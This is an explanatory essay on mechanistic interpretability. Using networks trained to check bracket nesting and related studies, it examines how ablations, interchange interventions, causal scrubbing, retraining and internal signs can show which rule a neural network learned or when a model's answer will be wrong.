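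Still, this doesn't show that the heads' specific function is to copy words. Disabling them also made correct answers in arithmetic less probable. The effect on copying was larger, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference between the two tasks. In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, the figure was 27%. The heads clearly matter for copying, but they may do something that GPT-2 needs for many other tasks.

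A researcher could easily make the same mistake with brackets. If disabling a head changes the answer to `)(`, the head might detect misplaced brackets, or it might do something necessary under either rule, such as comparing totals. As a control, the researcher can disable the same number of random heads, or random directions if the original ablation removed directions. The researcher can also compare the effect on strings that separate the two rules with the effect on ordinary strings.

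Even if altering a part of a model leaves its accuracy unchanged, that part may still affect which rule the model follows. Flattening the attention in Li and colleagues' networks lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on strings for which the candidate rules give different answers.

### Moving a value from one input to another

An interchange intervention can test a more specific claim, because it replaces information in the network instead of removing it. Researchers run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activity at a chosen place. They then run it on another input, called the base, insert the recorded activity at the same place, and let the later layers run. To predict the result if the network follows the proposed rule, they write the rule as a small program with named intermediate values and swap the corresponding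 value.

For the bracket task, let *equal* be True when a string has as many opening as closing brackets. Let *violated* be True when some prefix, meaning the first few symbols of the string, has more closing than opening brackets. The two rules are then

NESTED: *equal* and not *violated*

EQUAL-COUNT: *equal*

In this example, the base is `(())` and the source is `()))`. For the base, *equal* is True and *violated* is False, so both rules output True. For the source, *equal* is False, and *violated* is True because the first three symbols are `())`. If we replace the base's value of *violated* with the source's, NESTED computes "True and not True", so its output changes to False. EQUAL-COUNT does not use *violated*, so its output stays True.

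Both strings are of the kind the network saw in training. But no training string makes both *equal* and *violated* True, because any string that did would separate the two rules. The swap creates this combination inside the network, so we can see what the later layers do with it. We don't learn whether the network would correctly compute *violated* for a real separating string, so this test does not replace trying one.

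Researchers usually repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *PLOT* (2026) defines this as the fraction of base–source pairs for which the network and the program give the same output after matching swaps:

IIA = (pairs on which the two outputs agree) / (pairs tested)

IIA is a stricter standard than getting the right answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a paper from 2021, gives the example of a network with two true-or-false inputs that is correct on all four combinations. These combinations form 16 ordered pairs, and the program for the task has two intermediate values, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network and the program disagree after six of them, so the network's IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

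A high IIA may still be weak evidence of which of two rules a network follows. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory behind the method does not specify which swaps to test. In the bracket task, moving *violated* separates NESTED from EQUAL-COUNT only if the base is nested and the source contains a violation. Half of the training strings are nested, so at most a quarter of random pairs meet this condition. A network that follows EQUAL-COUNT perfectly would therefore have an IIA of at least 75% when compared with NESTED. To tell which rule the network follows, we need the IIA on just the pairs for which the two programs predict different outputs.

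We also need to check that we moved the right information. The string `()))` contains a violation, but it also has more closing than opening brackets. If the activity we moved encodes the bracket totals, the answer might flip even in an EQUAL-COUNT network. The string `((` is a good control because its totals are unequal but it contains no violation.

| Source moved into `(())` | NESTED, if we moved *violated* | EQUAL-COUNT, if we moved *violated* | Either rule, if we moved the totals |
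|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | False | True | False |
| `((` | True | True | False |

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in machine translation. If a translation model is trained on data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that makes it choose the masculine word in Spanish might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. We can't tell which from examples like the training data. We therefore also need to test the label we give to an internal value on inputs that separate the possibilities, such as sentences about female doctors.

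A network may spread a value like *violated* over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this by rotating the activity into new coordinates before the swap and searching for the coordinates that work best. If the search finds nothing, the value may be somewhere the researchers did not look, as the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. A long enough search may also succeed by luck.

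*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a control for lucky results. (The title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.) Researchers apply the whole method, including any search, to networks with random weights and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If two of 99 random networks match the score of the real one, *p* is 3/100. A low *p* means the result probably depends on something the network learned. It doesn't show that the network learned NESTED, so we should run the same search and test for EQUAL-COUNT.

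A successful swap can still be misleading. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, a 2026 study of an image model, cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a few directions altered a model's behaviour by activating a pathway that the model did not normally use. In the bracket task, inserting *violated* might set off a mechanism that a real misplaced bracket never would. Comparing the internal activity after the swap with the activity on a real separating string would help to detect this. Some researchers have also proved that several different explanations can pass the test if the search has enough freedom.

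### Scrubbing away what should not matter

Interchange interventions usually test one value at a time. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once by making every replacement that the explanation says should be harmless. If we claim that a component only detects whether a number is even, to borrow an example from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), we can replace its activity on 4 with its activity on 10, and the output should not change. Redwood Research turned this idea into a procedure:

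1. Pick an input at random and note the correct answer.
2. For each component that matters according to the explanation, pick another input that agrees with the first on the feature the component is supposed to compute.
3. For everything that should not matter, pick any input at all.
4. Work backwards through the network in the same way, so that different parts end up processing different inputs.
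5. Run this patchwork and compare its loss with the original network's.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Their explanation said that two heads compute whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, and a third computes whether any bracket is misplaced. The patched network kept 88% of the original's performance. This rose to 93% when they changed the explanation so that the first two heads also check for an opening bracket at the start. The first score had not revealed that this check was missing. When they added details of how the heads compute these features, the score fell to 72%.

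These percentages look better than they are. The researchers calculated them as

performance kept = 1 − (loss of patchwork − loss of network) / (loss with shuffled labels)

With shuffled labels the loss was 4.30, because the network gave confident answers that were often wrong. The patchwork that kept 72% had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that gave "balanced" that probability for every string would have had a loss of only about 0.57.

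When we use causal scrubbing to choose between rival rules, one false explanation can pass where the other would fail. Suppose that a network computes both *equal* and *violated* but follows EQUAL-COUNT, so it ignores *violated*. If we test the NESTED explanation on training strings, we may replace each value only with one from a string that agrees on it. These replacements never change anything that affects the output, so the NESTED explanation passes although it is false. Under the EQUAL-COUNT explanation, *violated* doesn't matter, so we may replace it with the value from any string, and this explanation passes too. It would fail if the network followed NESTED, because some nested strings would receive *violated* = True. To choose between the rules, we therefore need to check whether the rival explanation fails.

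Redwood Research note that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Suppose we claim that a single component computes the final answer. Whether we say it checks for "equal totals" or "properly nested", the claim picks out the same training strings and so allows the same replacements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than a full comparison by interchange interventions. The method can also be slow. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), it is impractical for complicated explanations because each route through the network needs its own inputs and the number of routes can grow exponentially.

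Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade his team to give up interpretability work. He also thought it was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. Ablation, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing all start with a finished network, so none of them can show why training produced it.

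### Training the network again

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of heads, the weight decay and the random seeds to find out which of these affected which rule a network followed. They trained 90 networks of each depth. Of the 66 networks that gave EQUAL-COUNT's answer to every separating string, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. The number of heads made no significant difference.

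The effect of weight decay depended on the network's depth. It made EQUAL-COUNT more common among networks with one or three layers, and NESTED more common among two-layer networks. Someone who had trained only two-layer networks might have concluded that weight decay favours NESTED in general. This is the usual mistake with training tests, because a change that makes a difference in one set-up may have no effect, or the opposite effect, in another.

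A single new run also proves little. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data changed a network's answers to more than 90% of the separating strings. Suppose 40% of runs learn NESTED and the rest learn EQUAL-COUNT, whatever the weight decay. If we train one network, change the weight decay and train another, there is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that the first learns EQUAL-COUNT and the second learns NESTED. With five runs at each setting, the chance that the first five all learn EQUAL-COUNT and the second five all learn NESTED is less than one in a thousand.

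To learn about inductive bias by changing the training data, we have to make sure both rules still fit it. If we add `)(` to the training strings with the label False, the network may well learn NESTED, but only because EQUAL-COUNT no longer fits the data. Qin and colleagues kept both rules correct by changing the sentences their models copied and leaving the questions unchanged.

Researchers can also change the representation that a network starts from. Here the control is a representation with the same amount of information in the wrong arrangement, such as the shuffled city coordinates that Yang and Park used. Or they can prevent fine-tuning from using a particular direction in the network's activity. If **h** is the activity and **u** is a direction of length 1, they replace **h** with

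**h**′ = **h** − (**u**·**h**) **u**

throughout fine-tuning, so that nothing can depend on how far **h** points along **u**. If the model then learns a different rule, the direction may have helped to produce the original one. But removing any direction could disturb training, so the comparison should be with random directions that carry about as much activity, and accuracy on ordinary inputs should stay the same. If the rule does not change, the direction might still have mattered in the original run, since the model could have encoded the same information elsewhere.

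These experiments answer the question about training most directly. They can also explain why two runs differ if researchers swap something between the runs, such as the starting weights or the representation learned in pretraining.

### Comparing many networks

When many runs end with different rules, researchers can look for something inside the networks that correlates with one of the rules. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention distinguishes brackets where a prefix is violated from brackets where none is. They counted a head if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% gave NESTED's answer to more than half of the separating strings. Such a head was present in 68% of all the networks that gave NESTED's answer this often.

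Something else could produce both the head and the rule. Depth, for example, affects both, since no one-layer network had one of these heads or learned NESTED. Comparing all 270 networks at once would therefore make the connection look stronger than it is. The connection still held among networks with the same depth and weight decay. In every multilayer setting with a real mix of outcomes, the typical network without such a head scored no better on NESTED than the bottom quarter of networks with one.

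A difference like this suggests where to look for the reason one run learned NESTED and another did not, but it doesn't show that the head causes the rule. In fact, ablating (disabling) one common type of these heads made networks follow NESTED more closely.

### Predicting the rule in advance

An explanation devised after the fact can be made to fit almost any results. Lee and colleagues therefore want interpretability claims to predict something new, as a scientific theory predicts the result of an experiment. They also want claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all three criteria.

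Li and colleagues tested how well a network's behaviour on ordinary strings predicts its rule. They fitted their predictors to 150 networks, and the predictors then ranked the other 120 by how likely each was to follow NESTED. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen NESTED network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. In a harder version, none of the networks used for fitting had the same combination of depth and weight decay as the networks being ranked.

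| Information used | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has one of the heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last row is the control, which uses only the settings and ignores what is inside the networks. Without it, a score of 0.85 would look like a success for interpretability, but the control scored higher. The internal evidence was useful when the settings were unfamiliar and the control did little better than guessing. Even then, the general statistics predicted slightly better than the heads the researchers had an explanation for, so a good forecast doesn't mean that the explanation behind it is right.

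These forecasts concerned existing networks whose answers the researchers could check at any time. Gurnee and colleagues took a greater risk by predicting that `@@` would disrupt a language model's line breaks before testing it. Their prediction also came from a specific claim about the mechanism, so a failure would have counted against that claim.

Li and colleagues also made forecasts for 79 models that turned statements into questions. These models differed essentially only in their seeds, so the training settings could not help predict which rule a model would follow. The researchers looked instead for heads that attend to the main auxiliary verb, which the hierarchical rule moves to the front. The forecasts scored 0.76, so these heads carry some information about why runs differ, but the forecasts cannot show whether the heads contribute to the difference or only accompany it.

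## Must internal evidence be causal to show which rule a model will follow?

An attention head might help us predict which rule a model will follow even if it does nothing to produce that rule, just as a falling barometer helps us predict rain without causing it. Li and colleagues think any reliable internal sign is enough. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue that only the features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave.

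Internal evidence that predicts a model's behavior without causing it may stop working when conditions change, as they always do when the inputs are unfamiliar. A barometer's reading, for example, falls when you carry it up a mountain, whether or not rain is coming.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general case for causal evidence. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of three kinds of question:

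- Does A go together with B?
- Does changing A change B?
- On this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

If we can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, the activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, that shows the change works under the conditions we tested, but not that it will work against a new trick for getting round the refusal. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

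But "Will this network follow NESTED?" is a question of the first kind, about what goes together with what, so the ladder alone doesn't show that we need causal evidence to answer it. We need a sign whose connection with the rule still holds for new inputs or new networks. Experiments are needed to test whether causal features provide better signs of this kind.

### What the bracket networks learned

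Li and colleagues trained 270 bracket networks, 15 for each combination of depth (one, two or three layers), heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three strengths). Each group of 15 combined five sets of starting weights with three orders of the same data.

Only three networks followed NESTED exactly, answering False to all 1,000 separating strings, and 28 answered False to at least 90% of them. Many more networks followed EQUAL-COUNT exactly. So when Li and colleagues predict that a network will follow NESTED, they usually mean that it comes closer to NESTED than to the alternatives.

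Eighteen networks classified the separating strings by their first bracket alone, a rule Li and colleagues call FIRST-SYMBOL. Unlike FIRST-OPEN, this rule ignores the bracket totals, so it gives True for `((` and doesn't fit the training data. The networks must have classified ordinary strings in some other way that they did not use on the separating ones.

All 18 were among the 30 networks trained with one layer and no weight decay, while all the one-layer networks with weight decay learned EQUAL-COUNT. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to check the first bracket early in training and later learn to override this check on ordinary strings. Weight decay would then gradually remove the unused check. Saved copies from earlier in training are consistent with this explanation: many one-layer networks that ended with EQUAL-COUNT appear to have gone through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase.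 However, they did not find the leftover circuit.

If they are right, an ablation tested only on ordinary strings would miss the part of the network that determines its answers on strings where the rules disagree.

None of the deeper networks learned FIRST-SYMBOL, and two-layer networks were the most likely to come close to NESTED. Three-layer networks varied most, and 20 of the 90 leaned strongly towards EQUAL-COUNT. Networks that settled on NESTED often did so long after they had learned to classify ordinary strings correctly.

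### Heads that track misplaced brackets

The heads that Li and colleagues used for their forecasts separate misplaced brackets from the others by how much attention they give them. To define this exactly, write *a(j)* for a head's attention to the bracket at position *j* when the network produces its answer. That position is a violation if there have been more closing than opening brackets up to that point, or *o(j)* < *c(j)*. A head tracks violations in a string if there is some threshold *t* > 0 for which one of these holds at every position:

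- *a(j)* ≥ *t* exactly when *o(j)* < *c(j)*, so the head favours violations;
- *a(j)* ≥ *t* exactly when *o(j)* ≥ *c(j)*, so the head favours the other brackets.

In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. Suppose a head gives that bracket 0.7 of its attention and each of the others at most 0.1. The head tracks violations in this string, because any threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 separates the third bracket from the rest. If the first bracket got 0.4 and the third 0.3, no threshold would separate them that way. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it tracks violations in enough strings to pass their 80% test.

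Most hierarchical heads are one of two types. Violation-detecting heads consistently give more attention to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last bracket is a violation, which means the whole string has more closing than opening brackets. Otherwise they favour the other positions. A separating string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation. A sign-matching head that follows its usual pattern will therefore attend less to the violations than to the other positions.

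Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. Having a hierarchical head was much stronger evidence that a network followed NESTED than lacking one was that it followed another rule.

The heads did not always behave the same way on separating strings as on ordinary ones. About 77% of the heads that were hierarchical on ordinary strings remained hierarchical on separating strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations. A description of what a head does on ordinary strings may therefore be wrong for separating strings, even when the head's presence correctly predicts which rule the model will follow.

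### A sign that works against its own rule

Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads cause networks to follow NESTED. They made every head attend equally to all the symbols available to it and left the rest of the network alone. This change doesn't make NESTED impossible, because earlier work had shown that a transformer can check brackets with equal attention.

In networks with violation-detecting heads, flattening made the answers to separating strings less like NESTED, as one would expect if the heads help to apply the rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, it made the answers more like NESTED. Flattening one head at a time had similar but weaker effects, and the results held when the researchers replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

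Sign-matching heads are therefore a good sign that a model has learned NESTED, even though they work against that rule. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning NESTED, or may be useful on ordinary strings and malfunction on separating ones. They don't think the heads are leftovers like the suspected FIRST-SYMBOL circuit, because weight decay made the heads more common.

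A detail in the appendices weakens this result. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues sorted the heads by what they did on separating strings. When they sorted them by what they did on ordinary strings, as a real forecast would require, ablating either type tended to make networks follow NESTED less closely. Researchers can identify the heads that clearly work against NESTED only with separating strings. Those heads also predict NESTED, but anyone who has the strings could look at the network's answers instead.

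The ablations' effects on familiar inputs also poorly predicted their effects on unfamiliar ones. The correlation between the effects of flattening on ordinary and separating strings was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate on ordinary strings but become unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

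This conclusion affects how to interpret their second experiment, on 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. The researchers searched the first three layers for an attention head that, in at least 80% of ordinary sentences, puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary verb just before the model writes the question. They found one in 59 models, and 76% of those favoured the hierarchical rule. Of all the models that favoured this rule, 85% had such a head.

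These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the hierarchical rule. Always guessing "hierarchical" would therefore be right for about 53, and guessing from the heads would be right for about 57. The heads carry some information, but as a yes-or-no test they add little here.

Ablating these heads changed the models' preference between the rules by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. The heads may be signs with no causal role, or the ablations may have missed their role, by Li and colleagues' own reasoning about backup circuits. The bracket study shows that a sign can have the opposite effect from the one its correlation suggests. Neither experiment provides a clear case of a sign with no causal role.

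### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues' argument draws on an old debate about science. Scientific realists think theories should describe what really exists, including things we can't see, such as quarks. Instrumentalists think theories are tools for predicting what we can observe. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side on how to interpret networks. They treat the claim that a network represents nesting as part of a scientific model of the network, and consider it good enough if it correctly predicts the network's answers.

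Li and colleagues point out that other sciences rely on correlations all the time. Geneticists compared people, without editing anyone's genes, and learned that those with red hair tend to respond differently to painkillers. Interventions can also mislead. Editing a cell's genes with the tool CRISPR can activate p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. Researchers who use the method may end up selecting cells in which p53 is defective, which confounds studies of cancer. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect that isolating a mechanism will be easier in a neural network.

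This is a fair warning about ablation, but it doesn't show that correlations are safer. The correlation between red hair and painkillers holds in the populations researchers have studied, but it may not hold in others. Similarly, the heads became less useful for prediction when the networks had unfamiliar combinations of depth and weight decay.

A second difficulty is that if only prediction matters, it's unclear why we should interpret anything. On the bracket networks, the 15 general attention statistics did slightly better than the heads. These include the largest weight and the average position that a head attends to, and none of them is defined in terms of nesting. On the question-forming models, the heads did slightly better, with 0.76 against 0.72. An instrumentalist can say that hierarchical heads are easy to understand, which may suggest further predictions, but this advantage seems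 to depend on the interpretation being at least roughly true.

Joshi and colleagues raise a related objection to the "pragmatic" approach, favoured by Nanda and others, of judging interpretability methods by their success on measurable tasks. They argue that success on one task supports a conclusion about another only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. The problem of rival rules therefore applies to the researcher's predictor as well as to the network.

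We may also want to change a model's behavior as well as predict it, and to choose an intervention we need to know what causes that behavior. For example, strengthening the sign-matching heads to get a network to follow NESTED would probably make the network less likely to follow it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, says that interpretability claims should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change that.

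### Checking whether one model's answer is right

Huang and colleagues study a single language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion parameters. They assume that researchers already know roughly how the model solves a task on familiar inputs. When the wording or some other irrelevant detail changes, they try to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. They used five tasks:

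- picking out the name that occurs only once in a short story about two people;
- saying whether a price lies between two others;
- naming the country that a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

The story task shows how their main method, counterfactual simulation, works. Given "Then, Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a book to", the model should say "Anna". Earlier research had found that models keep track of whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then produce the name in that position. The method has four steps:

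1. Use interchange interventions on familiar stories to find the activity that carries the position.
2. Run the model on a new story, for example one in which the names are those of ancient Chinese poets, and record this activity.
3. Insert the activity into *k* familiar stories that the model got right. If it means "first", the model should now produce the first name in each of them.
4. Count how often this happens.

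score = (number of familiar stories in which the swap has the expected effect) / *k*

The expected effect comes from the new story itself or from the model's answer to it. If the score is low, the model probably isn't computing the position correctly in the new story, so its answer is more likely to be wrong. Using several familiar stories averages out the influence of their other details.

Their second method, value probing, takes less computation. They train a simple linear classifier on familiar stories to predict "first" or "second" from the same activity. For a new story, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value. A score near 0.5 suggests that the activity lies between the two values and that the model may be uncertain. Neither method needs examples of the model's mistakes, which can be hard to collect when a model is usually right.

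Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes, which are classifiers trained to distinguish the activity behind right answers from that behind wrong ones. Some probes used activity picked out by causal tests, and others used activity that encodes only the background to the task. In each test, half the answers were right and half were wrong. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

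| Change to the task | Confidence | Probe, background activity | Probe, causal activity | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names in the story | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Different example cities | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| A misleading extra exam option | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
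| Harry Potter question reworded | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best for eight of the ten changes they tried, including these five. Its advantage was smaller on familiar inputs, where other methods sometimes beat it. On the price task, a probe on the last word of the question scored 0.96 on familiar inputs and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86. Choosing between the two by their results on familiar inputs would have favored the probe, even though it did worse after the change.

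The city task shows the same thing by degrees. Before the question, the model saw two example cities with their country. When the examples were in Vietnam, the model was nearly as accurate as usual, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. When the examples were in Suriname, the model made many more mistakes. Confidence scored at most 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

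Counterfactual simulation uses different activity from an ordinary probe, and it also runs the model again to see the effect of that activity. These results therefore don't show that the activity's causal role makes the difference. A fairer test is to use the same kind of probe on causal and background activity. Over the ten changes, this probe averaged 0.78 on causal activity and 0.68 on background activity. Causal activity did better in seven cases. In two of the others the scores were almost equal, and when the story task was reworded, background activity did clearly better (0.75 against 0.67). So causal activity is usually a more reliable guide, but some of the success of counterfactual simulation must come from the way it uses that activity.

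A causal role is not enough either. Huang and colleagues found that some activity in earlier layers did well on the interchange tests but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes it correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Value probing also used causal activity, and its results were uneven even on familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues' claim that only causal features can be reliable is too strong for their own data, since the probe on background activity scored 0.84 on the city task.

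Needing to know the mechanism beforehand limits the method in practice. A short program can solve the story and price tasks, so nobody would need to look inside the model to check its answers. On the exam questions, where such a method would be useful, the researchers knew only how models choose among lettered options, not how they reason about law or algebra. Counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence on familiar exam questions and only slightly better on those with a misleading option.

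### Where the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we see that the studies predict different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Many networks | Many inputs to one model |
| What they predict | Which rule a network follows | Whether an answer is correct |
| What they need to know first | How the sign and the rule go together in other networks | How the model solves the task |

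Internal evidence that helps show which rule a network follows may not help show which of its answers are right, and vice versa. A given network either has a hierarchical head or it doesn't, so we can't use the head's presence to pick out that network's right answers. The comparison of totals has a causal role under both NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT, so finding it doesn't show which of these rules a network follows.

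Counterfactual simulation also doesn't identify a rule by itself. If the position in a story no longer has its usual effect, the model may be guessing or may have switched to another rule. The method also measures success against whatever program the researchers chose. An EQUAL-COUNT network given `)(` would compare the totals correctly and could score highly on a test based on EQUAL-COUNT, even if someone wanted the network to follow NESTED.

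The studies disagree about how far causal findings carry over from familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues' method depends on finding a mechanism on familiar inputs and recognising it on new ones. Li and colleagues found that ablation's effects on ordinary strings hardly predicted its effects on separating strings. Lee and colleagues cite a similar failure, in which a feature that researchers had linked to refusal in chat-style text did not generalise to web text.

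Still, for each new input, Huang and colleagues check whether the relevant activity continues to have its usual effect, rather than assuming that the mechanism carries over. This may explain why their method works despite results like Li and colleagues'. It also suggests that a causal finding from familiar inputs is most useful as a starting point for a new test.

### Signs in larger models

Li and colleagues' approach needs many trained networks, including some that follow each rule. Nobody trains hundreds of copies of the largest language models, and Li and colleagues expect the choice of seed and any single head to matter less as models grow. One could instead fine-tune many copies of a single pretrained model, as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT.

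Another option is to look for a sign that works across different kinds of model. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compare such signs to cholesterol levels, which doctors used to predict heart disease long before they understood the biology. They studied image classifiers, in which the images of each class form a cloud of points in the network's activity. They measured each cloud's effective number of dimensions and a related quantity they call utility. Networks with low values tended to do worse when the researchers reused their internal features to classify kinds of object absent from the training data. Both measures predicted this performance much better than accuracy on familiar images did.

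Lee and colleagues then applied this to 20 publicly available designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on the original task, but where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they did better on new classes. This shows that a sign with no proven causal role can be useful for realistic models, without having to train each one many times. The result doesn't show which rule any of the models follows. They also note that different geometric changes can accompany the same failure, so such a measurement may not reveal what went wrong.

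Other signs have been less reliable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found features inside transformer language models that detected their target perfectly by one standard measure but produced more false positives when the inputs changed. The features that responded most selectively to the target also did not have the largest effects on the output.

A competition announced in July 2026 may provide better evidence about large models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, in which entrants predict whether a model that has correctly solved a difficult mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. The competition varies both the model and the input, combining at least eight models with 180 problems. In early tests on an eight-billion-parameter model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about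 8 percentage points, and a method based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe may be no better than guessing.

Entrants can use causal or non-causal methods, but the result won't necessarily settle whether internal evidence must be causal. A causal method might win for other reasons, such as using more computing power.

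### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would have to compare causal and non-causal signs while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could fine-tune a few hundred copies of a small language model on data that fit two known rules. In half of the copies, they would use only familiar inputs to look for internal features that correlate with one of the rules. They would then use interchange interventions to test which of these features affect the choice between the rules. Since familiar inputs may hide a feature's effect, they would repeat this test on separating inputs, where the two rules give different answers, but only in the same half of the copies.

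Next, they would choose pairs of features, one causal and one not, that predict the rule equally well in these copies. They would use the same kind of predictor for both and apply it to the remaining copies, some of which should have a different depth, weight decay or mixture of training data. If Huang and colleagues are right, the causal features should lose less accuracy as the settings change. If both kinds lose about the same amount, Li and colleagues would have good reason to say that a reliable sign is enough.

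The researchers could also train some copies with a penalty that discourages a particular feature from forming. If the feature only accompanies the rule and doesn't cause the model to follow it, the feature might disappear while the rule stays the same, and predictions based on the feature would then fail. This matters because developers who use a feature to choose between models may end up selecting for the feature instead of the rule.

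Li and colleagues have released all 270 bracket networks, so anyone could now try a rough version of this test by comparing how well violation-detecting and sign-matching heads predict behavior in unfamiliar settings. The result would be uncertain, because only about one in six networks with hierarchical heads has the violation-detecting type.

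## Can the evidence single out one rule?

Evidence about a network, causal or not, can fit more than one explanation. Several full descriptions of a network may pass every test. Even if NESTED fits the evidence much better than EQUAL-COUNT, the network may follow a third rule that nobody listed.

### Different mechanisms for the same rule

Two different explanations of how a network works can predict the same answer for every input, as the running-total and bracket-deleting programs for NESTED do. We can therefore know that a network follows NESTED without knowing which program it resembles. Different rules, however, give different answers for at least one input.

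Different mechanisms for the same rule can end up following different rules, because real mechanisms have limits. Suppose the first program's running total cannot go above 20, and the second program can delete at most 20 pairs. Both still give NESTED's answer to every string of up to 40 brackets, which covers all the training data. But when the string is `()` repeated 21 times, the running total never goes above 1, so the first program correctly answers True, while the second deletes 20 pairs, has one left, and answers False. Uncertainty about the mechanism therefore matters for generalisation when the candidate mechanisms would fail on different inputs.

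### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to check every part. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Researchers can look for a mechanism in two ways. In "where then what", they first find a circuit that reproduces the network's answers by itself, then work out what each of its neurons does. In "what then where", they first write down a candidate algorithm, then use interchange interventions to test whether parts of the network behave like the algorithm's intermediate values.

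Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activity. Each circuit allowed about 536 sets of labels on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

One neuron can take several labels. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It computes OR if we count any output above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only outputs above 1.5 as "on".

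Méloux and colleagues got a similar result when they started with algorithms. They tested two algorithms for XOR on this network. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different ways.

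As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

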